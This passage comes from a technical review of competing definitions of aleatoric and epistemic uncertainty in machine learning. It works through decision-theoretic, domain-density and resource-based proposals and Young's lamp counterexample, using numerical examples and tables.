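Here $x_0'\hat\beta$ is the prediction, $\hat\sigma$ the estimated standard deviation of the noise, $X$ the table of training inputs and $t$ a constant that sets the coverage. Under the square root, the 1 represents noise and the other term represents uncertainty about the line. That term is larger for inputs far from the training data.

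Suppose $\hat\sigma$ is 10 and the second term is 0.44. The half-width of the interval is then $10\sqrt{1.44}=12$ times $t$. With noise alone it would be 10 times $t$, and with uncertainty about the line alone about 6.6 times $t$. Those two half-widths add up to about 16.6 times $t$, not 12. Gruber and colleagues conclude that one can't split the total into a sum of the two uncertainties even in this simple case, and Kirchhof and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the two kinds are intertwined.

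Whether the two parts add depends on the scale. Their variances do add, since 100 plus 44 is 144, the square of 12. Gruber and colleagues also write the expected squared error as the sum of the noise variance, the variance of the estimate and the squared bias. The two parts are connected on any scale, because $\hat\sigma$ multiplies both terms, so noisier data also make the fitted line less certain.

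Their analysis of missing variables is a stronger objection. Suppose a commuter's journey takes 20 minutes on average in both dry and rainy weather, with a variance of 4 on dry days and 36 on rainy days, and half the days are rainy. Without the weather as an input, the variance is 20, and a model that assumes normally distributed times gives a 95% interval of about 8.8 minutes either side of the mean. That interval covers nearly all dry days but only about 86% of rainy ones.

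The usual account is that a missing variable makes aleatoric uncertainty look too high. In this example, leaving out the weather makes it look too high on dry days and too low on rainy days. Ordinary feature selection would also discard the weather, because it doesn't change the average journey time. Gruber and colleagues give the identity of the annotator as a realistic example. Knowing who labelled an image may not help predict the label, but some annotators are less reliable than others.

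### Starting from a decision

Instead of repairing the two definitions, Bickford Smith and colleagues start from what someone will do with a prediction. A person has to choose an action $a$ without knowing the outcome $z$, and a loss $\ell(a,z)$ measures the consequences. If $p$ expresses the person's beliefs, the best action $a^*$ is the one with the lowest expected loss under $p$. The uncertainty in $p$ is the loss that the person still expects after choosing it:

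$$h[p]=\min_a\,\mathbb E_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big]=\mathbb E_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a^*,z)\big]$$

The familiar measures follow from particular losses. Suppose the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[(a-z)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(z)+\big(a-\mathbb E[z]\big)^2$$

The best action is to name the mean, which makes the second term zero, and the remaining expected loss is the variance. Suppose instead that the action is to state a probability distribution $q$ and the loss is $-\log q(z)$. Then

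$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(z)\big]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The divergence is zero when $q=p$, so the best action is to report one's actual beliefs, and the remaining loss is the entropy.

Other decisions lead to other measures of uncertainty. For a doctor who considers a missed disease four times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, the expected loss is $4p$ without treatment and $1-p$ with it, where $p$ is the probability of disease. The smaller of these two losses is highest when $p$ is 20%, so a patient with a 20% chance of disease is the most uncertain case for this doctor, although entropy is highest at 50%.

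This also resolves the puzzle of the two coins, because each intuition is right for a different task. If the task is to estimate the chance of heads under squared error, the belief that it is "exactly 0 or exactly 1" is more uncertain than the uniform belief, with a variance of 0.25 against 0.083. If the task is to pick the correct value from 101 options between 0% and 100%, the order reverses, because a learner who has narrowed the options to two will be wrong half the time, while a learner with a uniform belief will be wrong 99% of the time.

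### Seven quantities under two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues identify the reducible part of uncertainty by comparing current uncertainty with the uncertainty expected after more data. This requires specifying a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. If a hospital scans only adults, its network's uncertainty about children may never fall, though it could if the same network were used at a hospital that also scans children. New data can also increase uncertainty in any single case, for example when a result contradicts a confident prediction.

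They argue that the two usual terms cover at least seven quantities. To see how much these can differ, suppose a coin has two heads, and an assistant recording the training tosses writes "tails" by mistake 10% of the time, while the test tosses are recorded correctly. The learner has seen no tosses and has a uniform belief about the chance of a recorded head, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit.

| Name | Quantity | Value (bits) |
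|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the prediction after unlimited data | 0.47 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that generates the training data | 0.47 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that generates the test data | 0 |
| Aleatoric | Average entropy of the currently plausible hypotheses | 0.72 |
| Epistemic | Fall in predictive entropy after unlimited data | 0.53 |
| Epistemic | Entropy of the belief about the parameters | 0 |
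| Epistemic | Mutual-information term | 0.28 |

The uniform belief has zero entropy only because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. Uncertainty about a neural network's weights can also be large without affecting its predictions, since many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat the mutual-information term as an estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. The fall is exactly 0.28 bits when averaged over every coin the learner considers plausible, but it is 0.53 bits for this coin and would be zero for a fair coin with accurate records. In their simulations, the estimate was poor when data were scarce, even with exact inference and a correct model. The estimate was closer to the information that the next observation would provide about the parameters, which may explain why it is still useful for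 choosing examples to label.

They also separate a model's uncertainty from its performance and from the spread of the data. In the earlier example, 60% of people labelled the image "cat" and the network gave "cat" a probability of 90%. The network's own uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the uncertainty in the human labels is 0.97 bits, and the expected loss is 1.42 bits. The last two depend on the human labels, so they cannot be calculated from the network alone.

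This is the most precise of the proposals to replace the two words, but it is harder to use because the loss is often unknown, and nobody has unlimited data or knows the process that will generate future examples. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this, and suggest estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data instead of splitting the total uncertainty. That estimate still relies on the model to predict what the new data will look like.

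### Domain uncertainty as a third kind

Aldomà and colleagues keep the two kinds and add a third. Both usual parts describe doubt about the label of a given input, and neither measures whether the input is one that the network should be classifying at all. They call doubt about this *domain uncertainty* and represent it by $p(x\mid D)$, the probability density of the input $x$ under the distribution that produced the training data $D$. Multiplying it by the ordinary prediction gives the joint distribution:

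$$p(x,y\mid D)=p(x\mid D)\;p(y\mid x,D)$$

If every member of an ensemble classifies a bird as a cat with 99% probability, the second factor does not reveal the error, but a good estimate of the first factor, the density, should be very low. The density could also indicate gradual change, such as photographs getting darker as winter approaches.

Aldomà and colleagues want a separate model of the inputs. This differs from the distributional uncertainty in the survey by Gawlikowski and colleagues, where prior networks express unfamiliarity through a broad distribution over class probabilities.

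Their evidence comes from the mixture of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers on which epistemic estimates did badly. When they weighted the network's highest class probability by the true input density, the resulting score was much better for selecting which images to decline. They knew the true density only because they had built the mixture themselves, so the result shows how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help if one could be built.

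Aldomà and colleagues discuss this objection at some length. Densities of images are very hard to learn, and Nalisnick and coauthors found in 2019 that deep generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Serrà and coauthors linked the problem to the models' tendency to give simple images a high density, whatever the images show. Measuring density in a network's internal features can help, though those features may lose the details that make an input unusual.

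Density also depends on how one measures the input, a difficulty that better models would not remove. In the earlier example of the cube, a uniform distribution over the side gives every length the same density. If the same cubes are described by volume, the density is four times as high at the small end as at the large end. A threshold on density can therefore reject different cubes depending on whether they are measured by side or by volume, even when the distribution is known exactly.

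Another objection is that the joint distribution mixes the sources of uncertainty again. A typical but ambiguous input, with a density of 0.02 and a top class probability of 50%, gets the same score (0.01) as an unusual but clear one with a density of 0.01 and a probability of 100%. Aldomà and colleagues concede that one can't distinguish the two inputs from the joint score alone. Reporting density and class probability separately would avoid this, and Choi and coauthors had already suggested using the density as a filter before classification.

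Three kinds may not be enough either. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) also proposes a third kind, *ontological* uncertainty, but defines it differently. It limits epistemic uncertainty to quantities inside the analyst's frame and uses ontological uncertainty for what the frame leaves out. Other fields call similar ideas model-structure, "deep" or Knightian uncertainty. A new disease that looks like an old one on a scan would be an example of ontological uncertainty, because the scan could have an ordinary density while the correct diagnosis is missing from the network's list of classes.

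### Keeping the words as loose labels

Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with their decision-theoretic view. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the words but stop treating them as two natural categories. They suggest using the plural, aleatoric and epistemic *uncertainties*, and stating exactly what either word means each time and what problem the estimate is meant to solve.

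Part of their reason is practical. In 2024, a new preprint with these terms in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day, so abandoning them would cut researchers off from much of the literature. The terms also convey intent quickly. An engineer can call sensor noise aleatoric to signal that the project will accept it, or epistemic to signal a plan to reduce it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defended the distinction for this second reason in 2009. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* likewise calls it "a modeling decision about where to stop refining", and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* describes it as unambiguous only within a given model.

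*JUCAL* shows that the terms can still be useful when their definitions are disputed. It acknowledges the competing views but commits to the definitions described earlier, so readers know which meanings are intended even if they disagree with the choice.

Loose labels can mislead readers, who will assume the definition they know. Hospital staff who read "low epistemic uncertainty" may conclude that the network has seen enough similar patients, when the number only means that five networks trained on the same scans agree. An estimate of how much 1,000 new scans from the same clinic should reduce the error rate would be more useful for deciding whether to collect more.

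## Whether epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes

A network's uncertainty about a patient can be entirely epistemic by the standard measure, yet new scans from the same clinic may not reduce it. This conflicts with a common definition in deep learning, under which epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes.

### A modeller's choice

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen used a broader definition in 2009. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering more data or by refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. They defend the distinction on practical grounds, because it helps engineers identify which uncertainties in a model further work could reduce.

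Whether uncertainty is classed as aleatory or epistemic can therefore change with the model, as the panel on earthquake hazards had found. *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates the same shift in ground motion prediction, where scatter that a simple formula treats as random becomes epistemic as the methods grow more sophisticated.

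Labelling uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric also affects calculations. Suppose a flood barrier has two pumps from the same batch, and engineers consider failure rates of 10% and 30% for that batch equally likely. Each pump then has a 20% chance of failing. If the engineers treated the failures as independent, they would put the chance of losing both pumps at 4%. But the unknown rate is the same for both pumps, so the correct figure is 5%, the average of 1% and 9%. Testing more pumps from the batch would reduce the uncertainty about the rate, but not the randomness of each failure.

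Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that both kinds of uncertainty often occur together. In the case of wind load on a building, they treat the wind itself as aleatory, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so the engineers' model of the randomness is epistemically uncertain.

Modellers can't always turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty by choosing a richer model. The word "aleatoric" covers both die rolls and radioactive decay. A die roll is random only relative to a model that leaves out details of the throw, since anyone who knew enough of them could predict the result. But Haußmann and colleagues point out that in standard quantum mechanics no richer model can predict when a radioactive atom will decay.

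Kendall and Gal's definition is narrower because it mentions only data. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the vocabularies of physicists and machine learning researchers, still describes the narrower meaning as the usual one in machine learning.

### A lamp in the cellar

Robin Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives a counterexample to this definition. The input $X$ is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit $J$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At $X=0$ the label is a fair coin flip regardless of $J$, and at $X=1$ the label equals $J$. All the training data come from $X=0$, and the task is to predict the label at $X=1$.

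An example is a house with a hidden switch. The hall lamp is on at random half the time, regardless of the switch, while the cellar lamp is on exactly when the switch is up. Someone who has watched only the hall has to say whether the cellar lamp is on.

| Observations | Total uncertainty (bits) | Aleatoric part | Mutual-information term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A million in the hall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
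| One in the cellar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the switch's position would be enough to know whether the cellar lamp is on, so the entropy decomposition classes the full bit of uncertainty about the lamp as epistemic. Watching the hall for longer can't reduce that uncertainty, but looking into the cellar once removes it.

Young also gives a version with noise. Suppose that a loose contact puts the cellar lamp in the wrong state on 10% of looks. Even someone who knows the position of the switch is then uncertain, and the mutual-information term is

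$$I(J;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid J)=1-H(0.9,\,0.1)\approx 1-0.47=0.53\text{ bits}$$

These 0.53 bits remain after any number of observations in the hall. Looks into the cellar reduce them quickly, as the following averages over the possible results show:

| Looks into the cellar | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information term (bits) | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

### The inconsistency theorem and the three parts

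The example leads to a theorem. Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both of these statements:

- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual-information term.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The proof uses the lamp without noise. Under the mutual-information measure, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic and the aleatoric part is zero. Under the definition based on training data, the bit is not epistemic, because more training data never removes it. Since there are only two categories, the bit must then be aleatoric, which contradicts the measure's aleatoric value of zero.

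Young's solution is to state which data someone is able to collect. Let $E$ be the current mutual-information term, $E_{\text{same}}$ the lowest value that unlimited data from the same source could bring it to, and $E_{\text{other}}$ the lowest value if one may also collect data from certain other sources. Then

$$E=\underbrace{(E-E_{\text{same}})}_{\text{sample-reducible}}+\underbrace{(E_{\text{same}}-E_{\text{other}})}_{\text{mechanism-reducible}}+E_{\text{other}}$$

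Young divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, *sample-reducible* uncertainty, which disappears with more of the same data, and *mechanism-reducible* uncertainty, which disappears only if someone changes where the data come from. Suppose a network has 0.6 bits of epistemic uncertainty about a child's scan. Unlimited scans of adults would lower this to 0.4 bits, and adding scans of children would lower it to 0.1. The sample-reducible part is 0.2 bits and the mechanism-reducible part is 0.3. The remaining 0.1 bits belong to neither, so the three kinds account for all the uncertainty only if the additional sources bring $E_{\text{other}}$ to zero.

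The theorem doesn't show which of the two statements to give up. One reason to keep the mutual-information term is that, as Paplhám and colleagues argue, it and other common epistemic scores estimate regret, the excess error over the best possible predictor. In the noisy lamp example, someone who has watched only the hall will predict 50/50, with an expected logarithmic loss of 1 bit. A predictor that knew the position of the switch would have an expected loss of 0.47 bits. The regret is the difference, 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual-information term. The term therefore measures what the learner is missing, even though more of the same data would not supply it.

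### When more data raises epistemic uncertainty

Observations in the hall leave the mutual-information term unchanged, but other observations can increase it. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, A and B, out of sight, and the task is to predict B. Coin A plays the role of the hidden bit. Knowing how A landed doesn't help predict B, so the full bit of uncertainty about B is aleatoric. A sensor then reports that the coins match. The uncertainty about B is still 1 bit, but anyone who knew A would now also know B, so the whole bit has become epistemic.

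Young gives an exact formula for the change. For a new observation $Z$, with the data already collected taken as given, the expected reduction in the mutual-information term is

$$I(J;Z)-I(J;Z\mid Y)$$

The first term is how much the observation reveals about the hidden quantity $J$, and the second is how much it would reveal to someone who already knew the answer $Y$. The sensor's report alone reveals nothing about coin A, but together with the result of coin B it reveals A completely. The formula gives $0-1=-1$, so the epistemic part grows by 1 bit.

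If the data from the familiar region can't distinguish between the possible values of $J$ at all, the first term is zero, so more data of that kind never lowers the epistemic part and may raise it. Young demonstrated this with Gaussian processes. Two hypotheses agreed about inputs between −3 and 3, where all the training data lay, but differed in how strongly the curve varies outside that range. At an input of 4, the epistemic part rose from 0.017 to 0.021 bits as the number of training examples grew from 2 to 32. The familiar data sharpened each hypothesis's prediction, which made the difference between the two clearer. The increase was consistent across repeated runs but very small, and at an input of 8 it was too small to measure.

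The result also provides a test. If the epistemic part falls significantly as familiar data accumulate, those data must contain some information about the hidden quantity. The test detected a fall in all ten trials where the data contained such information and in none of the ten where they didn't. But it requires a known list of hypotheses, so it can't be used on an ordinary trained network. A flat curve also doesn't prove that the data are useless, since the epistemic part may be falling too slowly to detect.

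### What ensembles measure instead

Researchers usually estimate the mutual-information term from the disagreement within an ensemble. Young proves that this disagreement can be far too low or far too high, depending on how the networks were trained.

An ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is too low when every network learns the same cautious prediction. Suppose each network trains on records from thousands of houses, and each house has a hidden switch in the cellar that sets the probability that a lamp is on to either 90% or 10%. For a new house whose cellar nobody has seen, the best prediction is 50%, and with enough training every network learns to give it. The networks then agree completely, so the entropy decomposition classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric. To represent the epistemic part correctly, half the networks would have to predict 90% and the other half 10%.

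Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000, while the correct value stayed at 0.53 bits. A calibration test would not detect this underestimate, because 50/50 is the right prediction for someone who has not seen the cellar.

When the training data leave some weights undetermined, an ensemble's reported epistemic uncertainty depends on how those weights were initialized. Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single example with inputs (1, 0) and answer 3. Training moves $w_1$ to 3 but never changes $w_2$, because $x_2$ is zero. For a new input (1, 1), each member of the ensemble predicts 3 plus its own random starting value of $w_2$. If the starting values have a standard deviation of $\alpha$, the ensemble's variance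 is $\alpha^2$. The correct variance is $\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the plausible values of $w_2$. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the reported epistemic uncertainty even though the data are the same.

In a larger linear problem with 60 weights and 20 examples, Young trained ensembles of 256 models at 11 different starting scales. The ensemble variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, but it was correct only where the starting scale equaled the true spread.

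Young expects practical ensembles to lie between these two extremes. The first applies to networks trained on many related tasks, as in the example with thousands of houses. A deep ensemble trained on one dataset is closer to the second, but the exact formula holds only for linear models.

### How common such cases are

The counterexample depends on strong assumptions. The training data must contain no examples from the cellar, and the hall lamp must give no information about the switch. The figure of 1 bit also requires both switch positions to be equally plausible in advance. Someone who was already 99% sure that the switch was up would have only 0.08 bits of uncertainty.

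If even a small share of the training examples came from the cellar, unlimited data would eventually remove the epistemic part. But "eventually" can mean a very large dataset. In the noisy version, the remaining uncertainty depends on how many cellar examples the training set contains on average. The table assumes that one example in 1,000 comes from the cellar:

| Training examples | Expected number from the cellar | Mutual-information term (bits) |
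|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.04 |

If the share were one in a million, the same values would apply to training sets a thousand times as large. When training data is limited, a rare region can therefore be almost as bad as a missing one.

Missing regions are common in practice. A lender learns about repayment only from applicants it has accepted, and a clinic for adults has no scans of children. The assumption that the familiar data reveal nothing about the missing region is less realistic, since adults and children share much of their anatomy. Most real cases probably mix the two reducible kinds of uncertainty, but Young's experiments all use artificial problems, so they don't show in what proportion.

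Kendall and Gal's results fit such a mixture, since adding outdoor training images lowered the epistemic measure for indoor scenes in one of their experiments but not in the other. Even that decrease is hard to interpret, because an estimate can change with the training procedure as well as with what the network has learned.

### Reducible by which resource?

Alamri and colleagues also consider it incomplete to ask whether uncertainty is reducible without specifying what could be added. They name three resources: data, model capacity (how complicated a relation the model can represent) and computation. In the earlier example of a curved class boundary, more data could remove the 4 percentage points of error from the badly placed line, and a more flexible model could remove the 10 points from using a line at all. More computation would help if training had stopped before finding the best-fitting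 line.

They also argue that a change in uncertainty means little without knowing how far the model is from the truth. For a single input, let $p$ be the true distribution of the answer and $q$ the model's prediction. Under the logarithmic loss, they compare two quantities:

$$\underbrace{H(q)-H(p)}_{\text{uncertainty gap}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{grounding}}$$

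A negative uncertainty gap means the model is more certain than it should be. The *grounding* term is zero if the prediction is exactly right and large if the model gives high probability to rare answers. The next table shows four predictions for an event with a true probability of 70%.

| Predicted probability | Uncertainty gap (bits) | Grounding (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
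| 90% | −0.41 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.49 |

A prediction of 30% has exactly the right amount of uncertainty but favours the wrong answer.

Each quantity then splits by resource. Write $U$ for the average entropy of a model's predictions, $q_n$ for the model that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $q_*$ for the best model in the chosen class. The average uncertainty gap is

$$U(q)-U(p)=\underbrace{U(q)-U(q_n)}_{\text{computation}}+\underbrace{U(q_n)-U(q_*)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{U(q_*)-U(p)}_{\text{capacity}}$$

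Under certain conditions, the data term equals the long-run fall in uncertainty that Bickford Smith and colleagues define in terms of expected loss. Any of the three terms can be negative, in which case adding the corresponding resource would make the model more uncertain.

Alamri and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial problem with two inputs, two classes and a curved boundary. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate every term. They repeated each experiment 100 times with new training sets.

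One experiment varied the amount of training data. A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units was overconfident when it had few examples. With more data, its uncertainty rose to the correct level and the grounding term fell towards zero. Anyone who expected more data to lower uncertainty would have wrongly concluded that the network was getting worse. A logistic regression, which can represent only a straight boundary, stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities justified, however much data it received.

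In the other experiment, they varied the width of the network's hidden layers from 1 to 64 units. With 20,000 training examples, networks with one or two units per layer were too uncertain. More data would hardly have changed this, so by the usual definition the excess uncertainty would count as noise in the data, but it disappeared as the networks became wider. With only 200 examples, the widest networks almost memorised the training set and became overconfident. In this case, the grounding term was lowest at an intermediate width, even though wider networks were more certain.

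The experiments support the claims about data and capacity, at least for a small problem. They don't test the claim about computation, because Alamri and colleagues trained every network until more computation would have made little difference. In a real application, the truth $p$ is unknown, so one can't calculate the grounding term or the uncertainty gap directly.

Their three resources also leave out the remedy in the lamp example. "More data" means more examples from the same distribution, and the averages in their formulas cover only inputs from that distribution. If every input comes from the hall, the cellar doesn't affect the average, and a model could score perfectly even if nobody had seen the cellar lamp. Haußmann and colleagues include such cases as *domain shift*, one of the four parts into which they divide epistemic uncertainty, and note that more data from the original domain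 doesn't remove it. The table compares the three schemes.

| What could reduce the uncertainty | Alamri and colleagues | Haußmann and colleagues | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation or better training | Optimisation gap | Training variability | – |
| More data from the same source | Estimation gap | Data variability | Sample-reducible |
| A more flexible model | Approximation gap | Model bias | – |
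| Data from a different source | – | Domain shift | Mechanism-reducible |

A further remedy, as in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of overlapping classes, is to measure another feature of each input.

### A defence of the two-way split

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defended the older terms in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). According to Alamri and colleagues, the four argue that the division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is sound once someone has stated the modelling setup, which determines what may change, such as the amount of data, the features or the class of models. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another, much as Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already cautioned. In this view, the apparent failures of the division are "better understood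 as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

This reply works for the lamp. If the setup allows only more observations in the hall, the uncertainty about the cellar is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. If it also allows a look into the cellar, the uncertainty is epistemic. Each setup divides uncertainty consistently into two kinds, and Young's three kinds result from comparing two setups. Comparing more setups would give more kinds, so the number three has no special significance.

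But the mutual-information term is 0.53 bits in the noisy version whether or not anyone may enter the cellar, because it depends only on what the learner knows now. Someone who defines the two kinds by the setup therefore can't also use this term as the general measure of epistemic uncertainty. Sale and Hüllermeier should be able to accept this, since both co-wrote Wimmer et al. (2022), which criticised the term. Young's theorem rules out a popular combination of definition and measure, but it doesn't refute the more careful version of the division that Sale and Hüllermeier defend.

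Young anticipates a similar reply, that epistemic uncertainty is reducible only "in principle", by some data or other. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses this wording. Young accepts that the definition and the mutual-information term agree when there is no limit on the data, but objects that researchers often act on the narrower definition even if they wouldn't defend it. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the same source, and some papers validate a method by showing that its estimate falls as the dataset grows.

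Young's other example is evidential regression, whose formula for epistemic uncertainty contains a number that acts like a count of observations. This example is less convincing because the network produces that number itself, and it need not increase as the real dataset grows.

The defence therefore answers the theorem only for work that describes its setup in enough detail. "More data" is not enough detail, because in the lamp example the answer depends on whether the data come from the hall or the cellar. If a network was trained on scans of adults, a hospital can't tell from a high epistemic score for a child whether to collect more scans of adults or start scanning children.
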